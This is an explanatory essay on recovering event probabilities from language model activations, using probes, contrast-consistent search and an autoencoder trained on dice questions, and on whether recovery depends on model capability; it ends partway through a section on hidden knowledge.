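# Does recovering probabilities from a language model's internals depend on how capable the model is?

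## Stated and recovered probabilities, and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. People also ask these models how likely something is, such as a candidate winning, a patient being ill or a die landing on 5. The number the model writes in reply is its stated probability. A recovered probability is one that researchers compute instead from the numbers inside the network as it processes the question. The two often differ. Researchers disagree on whether the recovered probability can be much better than the model's own judgment of events, and on how it changes as models become larger or more capable.

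### From a dice question to a written number

In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used dice questions such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?" because the true probability is indisputable. In this example it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The software first cuts the question into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds a transformation of what is already at that position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention + feed-forward, where h(ℓ) is the token's activation, its vector after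 layer ℓ. Every token has an activation at every layer, so reading one requires choosing a layer and a position. The usual choice of position is the last token of the prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that only this token has access to the whole question, because each position can draw only on the ones before it.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Generating a number like 0.17 takes several rounds. With the sampling temperature at 1, as in the dice study, tokens are drawn at random in proportion to their probabilities,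 so the same question can produce 0.17 on one run and 0.3 on the next.

To get the stated probability, Zhu and colleagues told the model to reply only with an intuitive number between 0 and 1. They derived the recovered probability from the activation of the last token at the final layer, just before the logits.

The logit margin lies between the two and needs a question with two possible answers. If the dice question is reworded as "Will the next roll be a 5, YES or NO?", the margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the margin is itself a fixed linear function of the final activation, m = u·h, where u is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. If the software restricts the answer to those two words and always takes the one with the higher logit, a positive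 margin means YES and a negative margin means NO.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) converts the margin m to a probability by applying softmax to YES and NO alone, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of −1.6 gives 0.17. This is the probability that the model writes YES, which may differ from the probability of the event. In that paper, replacing YES and NO with True and False changed the probability by about 0.1 but did not change the order of the cases.

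### Probes

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the language model's activations. In the standard method, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), they keep the language model's weights fixed, run many inputs through it, save the activations, and train the probe on them. Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation by a learned weight, add up the results to get a score s, and convert s to a value between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

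Probe designs differ in how many layers and tokens they use. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, compare a probe on one layer at the last token with one that uses all layers at every token. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, pool one layer's activations across the model's written reasoning.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training cases, so only its performance on held-out cases counts. In the dice study, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on true chances. Its estimates matched those chances almost perfectly in training (a correlation of 1.0), but the correlation fell to −0.13 on unfamiliar dice. The activations of their main model, Gemma-2-9b, have 3,584 entries, and the training set held 3,456 questions, counting the opposites. With more weights than training questions, a linear probe can fit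 almost any set of answers.

How much a held-out test proves depends on what the researchers hold out. Wu and Wei test on 36,000 examples that do not occur in training. Villuri and colleagues, whose questions ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises, train on 29 logical structures, test on the thirtieth, and repeat this until they have held out each of the thirty. Their test is harder because the probe has not been trained on the same argument about a different topic. Belinkov describes another check, devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which researchers randomise the training labels and conclude that the probe is memorising if it still does well.

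Even a probe that passes all of this shows only that the activations contain the information. The model may make no use of it.

### Recovery with and without answers

The dice probe above was supervised, meaning it learned from known answers. The answers used to train a supervised probe, called labels, can be true probabilities, yes-no facts, or marks for whether a reply was right. Supervision works well when labels are plentiful, but they are scarce for the questions where a better probability would be most useful. A probe can also learn a relation from its labels that the language model never computed, so the probe's success may be wrongly credited to the model.

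Unsupervised recovery replaces the answers with a rule that any sensible probabilities must obey. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They append "Yes" to a question, then "No", and take the activation for each version. They subtract each group's average, so that the probe cannot merely detect which word came last. Then they fit a probe that assigns a probability p⁺ to the Yes version and p⁻ to the No version, and choose its weights to minimise

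(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss penalises pairs of probabilities that don't sum to 1. The second penalises hedging, because otherwise a probe could score perfectly by giving 0.5 to every answer. If a probe gives 0.9 to Yes and 0.2 to No, the first term is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05.

That penalty on hedging suits questions with settled answers, such as whether cats are mammals, but works badly for dice rolls. The correct probabilities for rolling a 5 and not rolling a 5 are 1/6 and 5/6, which receive a penalty of about 0.028, while 0 and 1 receive none. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the rule that the probabilities sum to 1 in their unsupervised method, but don't penalize hedging.

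Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs (after an adjustment to balance the two answers) and 83.7% for a supervised probe. CCS doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both interpretations and kept the better result. This introduced a little supervision into the evaluation.

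A more serious problem is that many features besides truth also satisfy the rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any yes-no feature of the questions, some probe encodes that feature and achieves the best possible CCS loss. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Newer methods still have this problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of techniques on data with distracting features, on data where nearly every example had the same label, and on questions with no definite answer. No technique was reliable on any of the three.

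### What a reading aims at

A recovered probability can be meant to measure the true chance of the event, the model's own estimate of that chance, or the chance that the model's answer is correct. Papers do not always specify which, and the three are easy to confuse.

The dice study scores its readings against the true chance. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, instead try to recover the model's own estimate. They sampled 100 continuations of each number series from Llama-2-7B and trained probes to predict the mean, median and spread of those samples from activations alone. A perfect probe of this kind reproduces the model's forecast, including its errors. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also try to recover the model's own estimate, but they infer a single latent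 belief from many of its answers about one case rather than from its activations. Sarfati and colleagues train probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on forecasting questions, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, do the same on factual questions.

For example, suppose a model consistently puts the chance of rolling a 5 on a die at 0.30, however the question is phrased. Asked to predict in one word whether the next roll will be a 5, it answers NO. The true chance of a 5 is 0.17, so the chance that NO is correct is 0.83. A probe that returns 0.30 has recovered the model's estimate exactly but differs from the true chance of a 5 by 0.13. A probe that returns 0.17 matches the true chance but not the model's estimate. A probe that returns 0.83 is far from both, but it exactly matches the chance that NO is correct.

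The training labels largely determine which of these a supervised probe approaches. A probe trained on true chances will move towards 0.17, whatever the model's estimate is.

### Scoring

Suppose the same invented model states 0.30 for rolling a 5, 0.50 for an even number and 0.70 for a number below 6. The true chances are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83.

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1:

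r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The stated numbers differ from their average by −0.20, 0 and 0.20, the true ones by −0.33, 0 and 0.33. The patterns are exactly proportional, so r = 1, although two of the three probabilities are wrong. Mean squared error catches what correlation misses. The errors are 0.13, 0 and −0.13, and the average of their squares is about 0.012.

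When the true chance is unknown, as in forecasting, researchers compare the probability with the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. The mean squared error is then called the Brier score. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A Brier score from one study is not comparable with a mean squared error against the true chance from another. A forecaster who correctly gives a 5 a 1/6 chance on every roll of a die has zero error against the true chance, but a Brier score of about 0.14 over many rolls, because each roll is random.

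A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting claims into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of claims that were true, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. If a model makes 50 claims at 0.9, of which 35 are true, and 50 at 0.4, of which 20 are true, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10. A low ECE doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, because a forecaster who answers every question with the overall rate at which the events occur also gets an ECE of 0.

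AUROC measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two events that happened got 0.8 and 0.4, and two that did not got 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each event that happened with each that did not gives four pairs, three of them in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Wu and Wei report 1 − AUROC, which they call probe error and which is 0.25 in this example. Gekhman and colleagues use a similar measure, K, which compares right and wrong candidate answers to a single question. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and ordering five of them correctly gives a K of 0.625.

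Since AUROC depends only on order, halving every number in the example leaves it at 0.75 but may make the calibration much worse. Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of a forecasting model that has 8 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers). The two ranked right and wrong forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the stated confidence's was 0.093. Forecasts that the model put at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Villuri and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They asked it to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. Its logit margins all lay on the YES side of zero, so it answered YES every time and its accuracy was exactly 50%. The margins still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC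 of 0.887.

Incoherence is the only measure here that can be calculated without knowing the true chance or the outcome. It is |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|, or how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite are from summing to 1. A model that states 0.30 for a 5 and 0.83 for anything else has an incoherence of 0.30 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.13.

Probabilities with low incoherence can still be inaccurate. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails. These are coherent because they sum to 1, but both are far from the correct value of 0.5. Correcting incoherence can also slightly increase the error. For example, dividing 0.30 and 0.83 by their total gives about 0.27 and 0.73, which sum to 1, but the mean squared error against 1/6 and 5/6 rises from 0.0089 to 0.0098 because 0.83 was nearly right and the correction moves it away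 from 5/6.

### Three meanings of capability

"More capable" also means different things in different studies. In the dice study it means judging competence, which is how accurate and consistent a model's own stated probabilities are for the events in question. Gemma-2-9b's stated probabilities have a correlation of 0.80 with the true chances and an average incoherence of 0.13, compared with 0.67 and 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8b. The models have roughly 9 and 8 billion parameters, so size can hardly explain much of the difference.

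Wu and Wei measure capability by parameter count, using 20 models from five families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe error does not involve stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder order their models by the Artificial Analysis index, a general benchmark score. Parameter count, index score and skill at probability problems tend to rise together, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the others, since a large model with a high index may still be poor at dice problems.

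Researchers have read the evidence in three ways. The first is that how well a model can judge limits how good a probability recovered from its activations can be, a view that draws on the comparison of Gemma and Llama. The second is that models hold better estimates than they state, so a recovered probability can beat a stated one. Gekhman and colleagues support this view with factual questions. The third is that most of the difference arises at the output step, where the model turns a good internal ranking into a poor answer. This fits the all-YES model of Villuri and colleagues.

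## The view that a model's own judgment limits what can be recovered

If a model never works out how likely an event is, its activations may hold no good estimate to recover. Burns and colleagues accepted this limit when they introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs a model that can tell true statements from false ones and does so while processing the text. Zhu and colleagues similarly concluded, after comparing two models on dice questions, that a model has to be good at estimating how likely events are before their method can recover accurate probabilities from it.

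This view could mean that models that judge events well also tend to yield good recovered probabilities, or that a recovered probability can never be better than the model's own judgment. The dice results give the first claim some support, though only from two models. The second is much harder to defend, and some of the evidence against it comes from the same study.

### From opposite questions to log odds

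Zhu and colleagues wrote 1,728 questions about dice with 3 to 17 sides, rolled between one and five times. They paired each question with its opposite, such as rolling a 5 and not rolling a 5. They ran all 3,456 questions through Gemma-2-9b and saved the activation of the last token at the final layer.

They then trained a variational autoencoder on these activations. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input down to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Here the first half, the encoder, turns the 3,584 entries of an activation into 10 latent variables, and the second half, the decoder, tries to turn those 10 back into the original 3,584. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each variable, and the decoder works from values drawn at random within that spread. Training maximises

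E[log p(e | z)] − β · D(q(z | e) ‖ p(z)),

where e is the activation and z stands for the 10 variables. The first term rewards faithful rebuilding. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output q moves away from p, a bell curve centred on zero, so the encoder has a reason to keep only what it needs. Zhu and colleagues set the weight β to 5.

So far this is a standard technique. They add a second kind of training step, in which they flip the sign of the first latent variable, leave the other nine unchanged, and train the decoder to output the activation for the *opposite* question. Training switches between the two kinds of step every 10 batches, and each batch contains 128 activations and their opposites. Both questions have the same number of rolls and sides, so the other nine variables can encode these. The first variable has to encode whatever distinguishes a question from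 its opposite, in a form that changing the sign can reverse.

The log odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so an event and its opposite have log odds of the same size with opposite signs. For example, a 1-in-6 chance has log odds of ln(0.2), or −1.61, and the opposite event, with a chance of 5/6, has log odds of ln(5), or +1.61. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the first variable as log odds. They rescale it with a temperature of 5, the same value as β, and then convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The autoencoder is never given true probabilities.

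The flip also removes the need for contrast-consistent search's penalty on hedging, which made that method a poor fit for dice. If the first variable stayed at zero, flipping it would change nothing, and the decoder could not produce the opposite question's activation. The variable therefore has to move away from zero, but nothing forces it to an extreme.

The variables were fairly interpretable. When Zhu and colleagues regressed features of the questions on them, the true probability depended mostly on the first variable. One of the other nine accounted for half the variance in the number of rolls, and another for 61% of the variance in whether the question used "equal to", "more than" or "less than".

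They also tried leaving out the sign-flipping step, which left an ordinary autoencoder. No variable in it had a clear relationship between questions and their opposites. The best candidate had a correlation of only −0.31 across pairs, where a perfect one would have −1, and the probabilities read from it were less coherent and less accurate. The sign-flipping step therefore helps, but it isn't clear why, because removing it also removed all information about which questions were opposites of each other. Burns and colleagues had a simpler method that uses the pairs but ignores the rule about sums. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction in which the differences vary most. Its accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions much more often than independent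 methods of the same accuracy would. Their results suggest that contrast-consistent search gets most of its accuracy from the pairing and little from the rule. Running the simpler method on the dice activations would show whether the same is true for them.

### What came out of Gemma

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on combinations of dice absent from the training questions: six 6-sided dice, four 10-sided, three 12-sided and two 16-sided. These gave 480 questions, each with its opposite. Gemma's stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 with the true chances, a mean squared error of 0.093 and an average incoherence of 0.137. The recovered probabilities had the same correlation, a mean squared error of 0.101 and an average incoherence of 0.038.

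Recovery therefore removed most of the incoherence but did not significantly change accuracy (error rose slightly, p = 0.12). The recovered and stated numbers were also correlated at 0.90, so the method seems to have found something close to what Gemma was about to write.

Better coherence is only a weak reason to use recovery, because a simpler method does at least as well. Dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its total reduced incoherence to 0.002 without using the model's internals, compared with 0.038 for recovery. Zhu and colleagues describe the two results as statistically indistinguishable, citing a test with p = 0.31, but the confidence intervals in their results table don't overlap.

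Some of the incoherence in the stated numbers may be noise. Gemma's written answers are drawn at random, while the activation at the end of the prompt is the same every time. If a model's answers scatter around perfectly coherent averages in a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12, the average incoherence will be about 1.13 × 0.12, or 0.135, which is almost exactly Gemma's figure. The incoherence score can't be used to distinguish such a model from one whose underlying estimates conflict. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on a different rule, the law of total probability, and reworded each question to separate noise from persistent incoherence. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent incoherence that varied from question to question.

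Newer open models still have this problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.122. This is close to Gemma's figure, though the questions were different. When the probabilities were taken from the same model's scores for its first output token, the sum differed from 1 by 0.293, so reading a probability from nearer the model's internals does not by itself make it more coherent.

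Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that worked better than their own. They put both events in one prompt and let Gemma reason before giving its two probabilities. On the same test questions, incoherence fell to almost zero, the correlation with the true chances rose to 0.81 and the error fell to 0.07. Because they changed two things at once, it is hard to tell which helped, but seeing both events together is the obvious explanation for the coherence, and reasoning is a plausible one for the accuracy.

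This complicates the idea of a limit, because Gemma judges better when it reasons than when it answers quickly. The activation at the end of the prompt comes from a single pass through the network. When Gemma writes out its reasoning, each new token takes another pass, with the earlier steps available as input. The recovered probability matches the quick answer but falls short of the reasoned one. If judgment limits what can be recovered, the limit for a reading at the end of the prompt is what Gemma can work out in one pass, and a reading at the end of the reasoning might have a higher limit.

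### Gemma and Llama compared

The main evidence for this view comes from repeating the procedure on Llama-3.1-8b. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the training questions, which matters less than it would for a supervised probe because the autoencoder was never given the answers.

| On the 1,728 training pairs | Gemma-2-9b | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: correlation with true chance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
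| Recovered: correlation with true chance | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Recovered: mean squared error | 0.059 | 0.113 |
| Stated: incoherence | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Recovered: incoherence | 0.023 | 0.07 |

Llama is worse on every row. Recovery made its probabilities more coherent but slightly less accurate, raising the error from 0.097 to 0.113. Gemma's results also fit this view. From the training dice to the larger test dice, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.73 for its stated probabilities and from 0.83 to 0.73 for the recovered ones. Recovery got worse along with the model's judgment, although the autoencoder also had not been trained on the larger dice.

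Still, two models can't establish a trend. If judging competence were unrelated to recovery, the model with the better judgment would still show better recovery half the time. The rows of the table aren't separate confirmations, since they all describe the same two models. Gemma and Llama also differ in developer, training data and architecture, any of which could affect how easy their activations are to read. Zhu and colleagues report results only for Llama's final layer, and the final layer was not the best one for Gemma.

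Llama's numbers also contain a clue that its stated probabilities are not a ceiling. The stated and recovered probabilities are about equally good, with correlations of 0.667 and 0.653 with the truth, but their correlation with each other is only 0.562. They make different mistakes, so combining them should help. If both are put on the same scale and averaged, the correlation of the average with the truth is

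(0.667 + 0.653) / √(2 × (1 + 0.562)) ≈ 0.75.

That is clearly better than the 0.67 from the stated probabilities alone, so Llama's activations must hold some information about the true chances that its stated probabilities lack. Part of the gain may come from averaging out the randomness in the stated probabilities, which could also be done by asking Llama several times and averaging its answers.

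Burns and colleagues make a wider comparison, although on yes-no questions instead of probabilities. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets for five older models. The models' own answers are adjusted to balance the two options.

| Model | Own answers | Contrast-consistent search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
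| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |

Across these five models, the correlation between the first two columns is about 0.85, and between the first and third about 0.83. Models that answer better tend to give better readings, as the association predicts. The sample is still very small, though five models are better evidence than two.

The same table also provides evidence against a ceiling. Contrast-consistent search was more accurate than the model's own answers in four of the five cases, by nearly 13 points for T5. GPT-J's answers were little better than guessing, yet a supervised probe on its activations was right 78% of the time. In another test, Burns and colleagues arranged the prompts for DeBERTa so that its outputs would reveal little about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy from the outputs was 71.6%, while contrast-consistent search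 reached 93.7%. Sentiment is easy to detect, and a model may represent it without being set up to report it. Estimating the sum of six dice is a different kind of task, so this result may not carry over to it.

A better test of the view would use a single model, keeping size, family and architecture the same, and vary how well it judges. The problems in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) would suit this test. Eight recent models averaged 0.96 accuracy on standard exercises but 0.59 on counterintuitive ones designed to trigger misleading rules of thumb. Disguising the wording of familiar problems lowered performance by over 20%, and adding a misleading suggestion lowered it by up to 34%. With open models, researchers could recover probabilities for both kinds of problem and check whether the recovered probabilities become less accurate when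 the answers do. If they stayed accurate while a misleading suggestion made the answers worse, that would be strong evidence against the view.

### Earlier layers

Zhu and colleagues repeated the recovery at nine of Gemma's layers, again on the training questions. The last layer is number 41.

| Layer | Incoherence | Correlation with stated probability | Correlation with true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
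| 41 | 0.023 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 37 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 33 | 0.038 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 29 | 0.021 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.034 | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| 19 | 0.020 | −0.87 | −0.79 |
| 15 | 0.018 | −0.68 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 0.014 | −0.45 | −0.47 |

Layer 37 stands out because its readings have a correlation of 0.89 with the true chances, compared with 0.80 for Gemma's stated probabilities. These readings also follow the stated probabilities less closely than the last layer's readings do. Taken at face value, these results mean that Gemma had a better estimate four layers before the end than the one it stated.

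Picking layer 37 required knowing the true chances, which introduces some supervision. The nearest measured layers, 33 and 40, reach only 0.77 and 0.82, and the best of nine results will tend to look better than it is. The result would be more convincing if it held up on the new dice and over several training runs. Still, it is the dice study's most direct evidence on whether stated probabilities limit what can be recovered, and it suggests that they do not.

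The incoherence column shows that the readings from layer 10 are the most coherent, but they are also the least accurate. Incoherence is a useful warning sign for stated probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, large discrepancies marked inaccurate answers within each of the seven models. It is much less useful for recovered probabilities, because the training pushes all readings toward coherence, whether or not they are accurate.

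### Upside-down probabilities

From layer 25 down, the correlations are negative, so the method tends to give higher probabilities to less likely events.

The reason is that the training doesn't distinguish an event from its opposite. Suppose an autoencoder has learned to represent a 1-in-6 chance as −1.61 and its opposite as +1.61. If we swap the two signs everywhere and adjust the decoder to match, it rebuilds every activation exactly as well as before. The penalty term doesn't change either, because a bell curve centred on zero is symmetrical. But the probability of rolling a 5 changes from 1/6 to 5/6, and both versions are coherent.

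If the sign at each layer were an independent coin toss, a single clean break like the one between layers 25 and 29 would appear only about 3% of the time. So some property of the activations, shared by neighbouring layers, probably influences which sign training produces. This doesn't much help someone who doesn't know the answers tell whether a reading is inverted, but one or two known answers make the sign easy to correct. Once corrected, the layer 19 readings give a correlation of 0.79, about as good as Gemma's stated probabilities, even though layer 19 is less than halfway through the network.

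The scale of the log odds is uncertain too. Doubling them all turns 1/6 into 1/26 and 5/6 into 25/26, which still sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues fix the scale with the weight β and the temperature. That choice affects their mean squared errors but not the order of the events.

More rules would help with both problems. Burns and colleagues suggested using "and" and "or" to work out which side of a probe means true. If the probe puts two statements on different sides, one must be true and the other false, so whichever side it puts the claim that both are true on is the false side. A version for probabilities would use the fact that rolling a 5 twice in a row cannot be more likely than rolling it once. The true chances are 1/36 and 1/6. An upside-down reading gives 35/36 and 5/6, which breaks the rule.

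The six faces of a die would also settle the scale. Their probabilities must sum to 1, but they sum to 5 in an upside-down reading and to only 0.23 with doubled log odds. These checks don't require knowing the answers, but they do require a model that handles the combined questions sensibly, which can't be assumed. *Beyond Calibration* compares Qwen with Jev, a model that supplies probabilities directly. Jev does fairly well on pairs of opposites, where its probabilities miss a total of 1 by 0.064. When exactly one of three options is true, its probabilities for the three exceed 1 by 0.14.

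Adding more rules of probability cannot establish whose estimate the method has found, because a character's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues inserted the opinion of a character, Alice, into prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and almost half the probes matched her answers on that topic. The probes differed only in their random starting values. This risk is fairly low for dice questions that include no characters, and higher for questions about politics or medicine, where a model has read many conflicting opinions.

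Another possibility is that the first variable responds partly to wording. A variable that only marked which question in each pair was negated would flip every time. That can't fully explain Gemma's results, since the readings also put different events in roughly the right order, but it could contribute. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search to harmful and harmless statements in 16 models, and checked for this effect by replacing the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell for models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, which suggests that those readings had depended on what the negation meant. The same substitution would work for dice. Sadiekh and colleagues also warn that scores from contrast-consistent search are not probabilities in the usual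 sense, since those for contradictory statements need not sum to 1.

### What a reader can extract

A more general argument underlies the experiments. A simple reader, such as a linear probe, can only weight and add the model's activations. If it recovers a good probability, the model must already have done the difficult computation and represented the result in a form that is easy to read. The probe therefore can't recover a good probability from a model that can't do that computation.

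Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. Let V be the set of readers that are allowed, for example all linear probes. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the reader predicts Y without X.

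For dice, let Y be whether an event is more likely than its opposite. Every question is paired with its opposite, so the answer is yes half the time (leaving out ties), and a reader with no input has an average surprise of 1 bit. Suppose the best linear probe on the activations is right 90% of the time and has a confidence of 0.9 in each answer. Its average surprise is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the activations hold 0.53 bits of usable information for a linear probe. If a linear reader of the raw text can only guess, the text holds no usable information for that reader. A reader that can do the arithmetic gets the full bit from the text.

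Processing can increase usable information, even though it can never add information in the ordinary information-theoretic sense. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a tangled encoding can hold a lot of information but very little that a given reader can use. The readings from Gemma are consistent with this. Ignoring the sign, their correlation with the true chances rises with further processing, from 0.47 at layer 10 to 0.79 at layer 19 and 0.89 at layer 37.

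The argument depends entirely on keeping the reader simple, because the model's judgment sets a limit only for a restricted set of readers. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certainly true. They proved that a network's activations then contain exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence does. A powerful enough reader could recover the words from the activations and compute the property from those. A dice question states the number of dice, the number of sides and the outcome, which is all the reader needs to compute the answer. By this measure, the activations of Gemma, Llama and a network with random weights would be equally informative.

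Researchers disagree about whether to restrict probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best-performing probe because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the representation. They see no real difference between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns it. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), want to distinguish the two. Their control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so a probe can solve it only by memorizing the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 0.92 on the real task and 0.90 on the control has a selectivity of 0.02, so its 0.92 is weak evidence that the representation encodes the task. In Hewitt and Liang's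 tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Which side is right depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants the best possible probability has no reason to limit the reader's power, though for dice it would be better to calculate the probability directly than to use a language model. If the purpose is to find out what the model has computed, the reader has to be too weak to compute the probability itself.

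The autoencoder in the dice study is a complex reader. Its encoder has three layers, and in Gemma's case each connection between two full-width layers involves about 12.8 million weights. But it is trained without answers, and nothing rewards correct odds, so there is no particular reason to expect it to learn dice arithmetic. This makes it more plausible that the probabilities came from Gemma. The autoencoder could still pick up a shortcut, such as the size of the number in the question, that happens to correlate with the true probability. Running the same method on a copy of Gemma with random weights would show how well shortcuts alone can perform.

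The supervised linear probe in the same study is simple in form, but it had more weights than training questions. Its perfect training score therefore means little, because it could have fit random labels about as well. It failed on the new dice, as did a second version that predicted the probabilities directly instead of their log odds. These failures are weak evidence of what Gemma's activations contain. A probe with far more training questions, or with a penalty on large weights, would be a fairer test.

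Dice questions are convenient because the true chances are known, but they are also the questions on which a probe can most easily calculate the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. A probe can't calculate a little-known composer's birthplace from the prompt, and if it was trained only on other people's birthplaces, it can't have learned this one in training. If it can still tell the right answer from the wrong ones, the knowledge almost certainly came from the language model.

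## The view that models hold better estimates than they state

According to the second view, a model's activations often contain a better estimate than the number it writes, because some of the information is lost when it writes the answer. Sarfati and colleagues describe overconfidence in their forecasting model as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls the problem a "readout failure" rather than a capacity limit. It cites probes that separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. If this view is correct, recovery may work well even when a model's stated probabilities are poor.

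When a probe improves on a model's stated probabilities, better ranking is stronger evidence than better calibration that the activations hold information the written answer leaves out. Most of the probes in this debate are trained on labels, and a probe can learn from labels alone that the model is right about 40% of the time. A probe that learned only this could be much better calibrated than an overconfident model without using any information from the model's activations. Better ranking is harder to get this way, because the probe needs information that separates one case from another.

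### Right answers that a model doesn't write

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact by how it ranks candidate answers to a question. They use the model to score each answer, and their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

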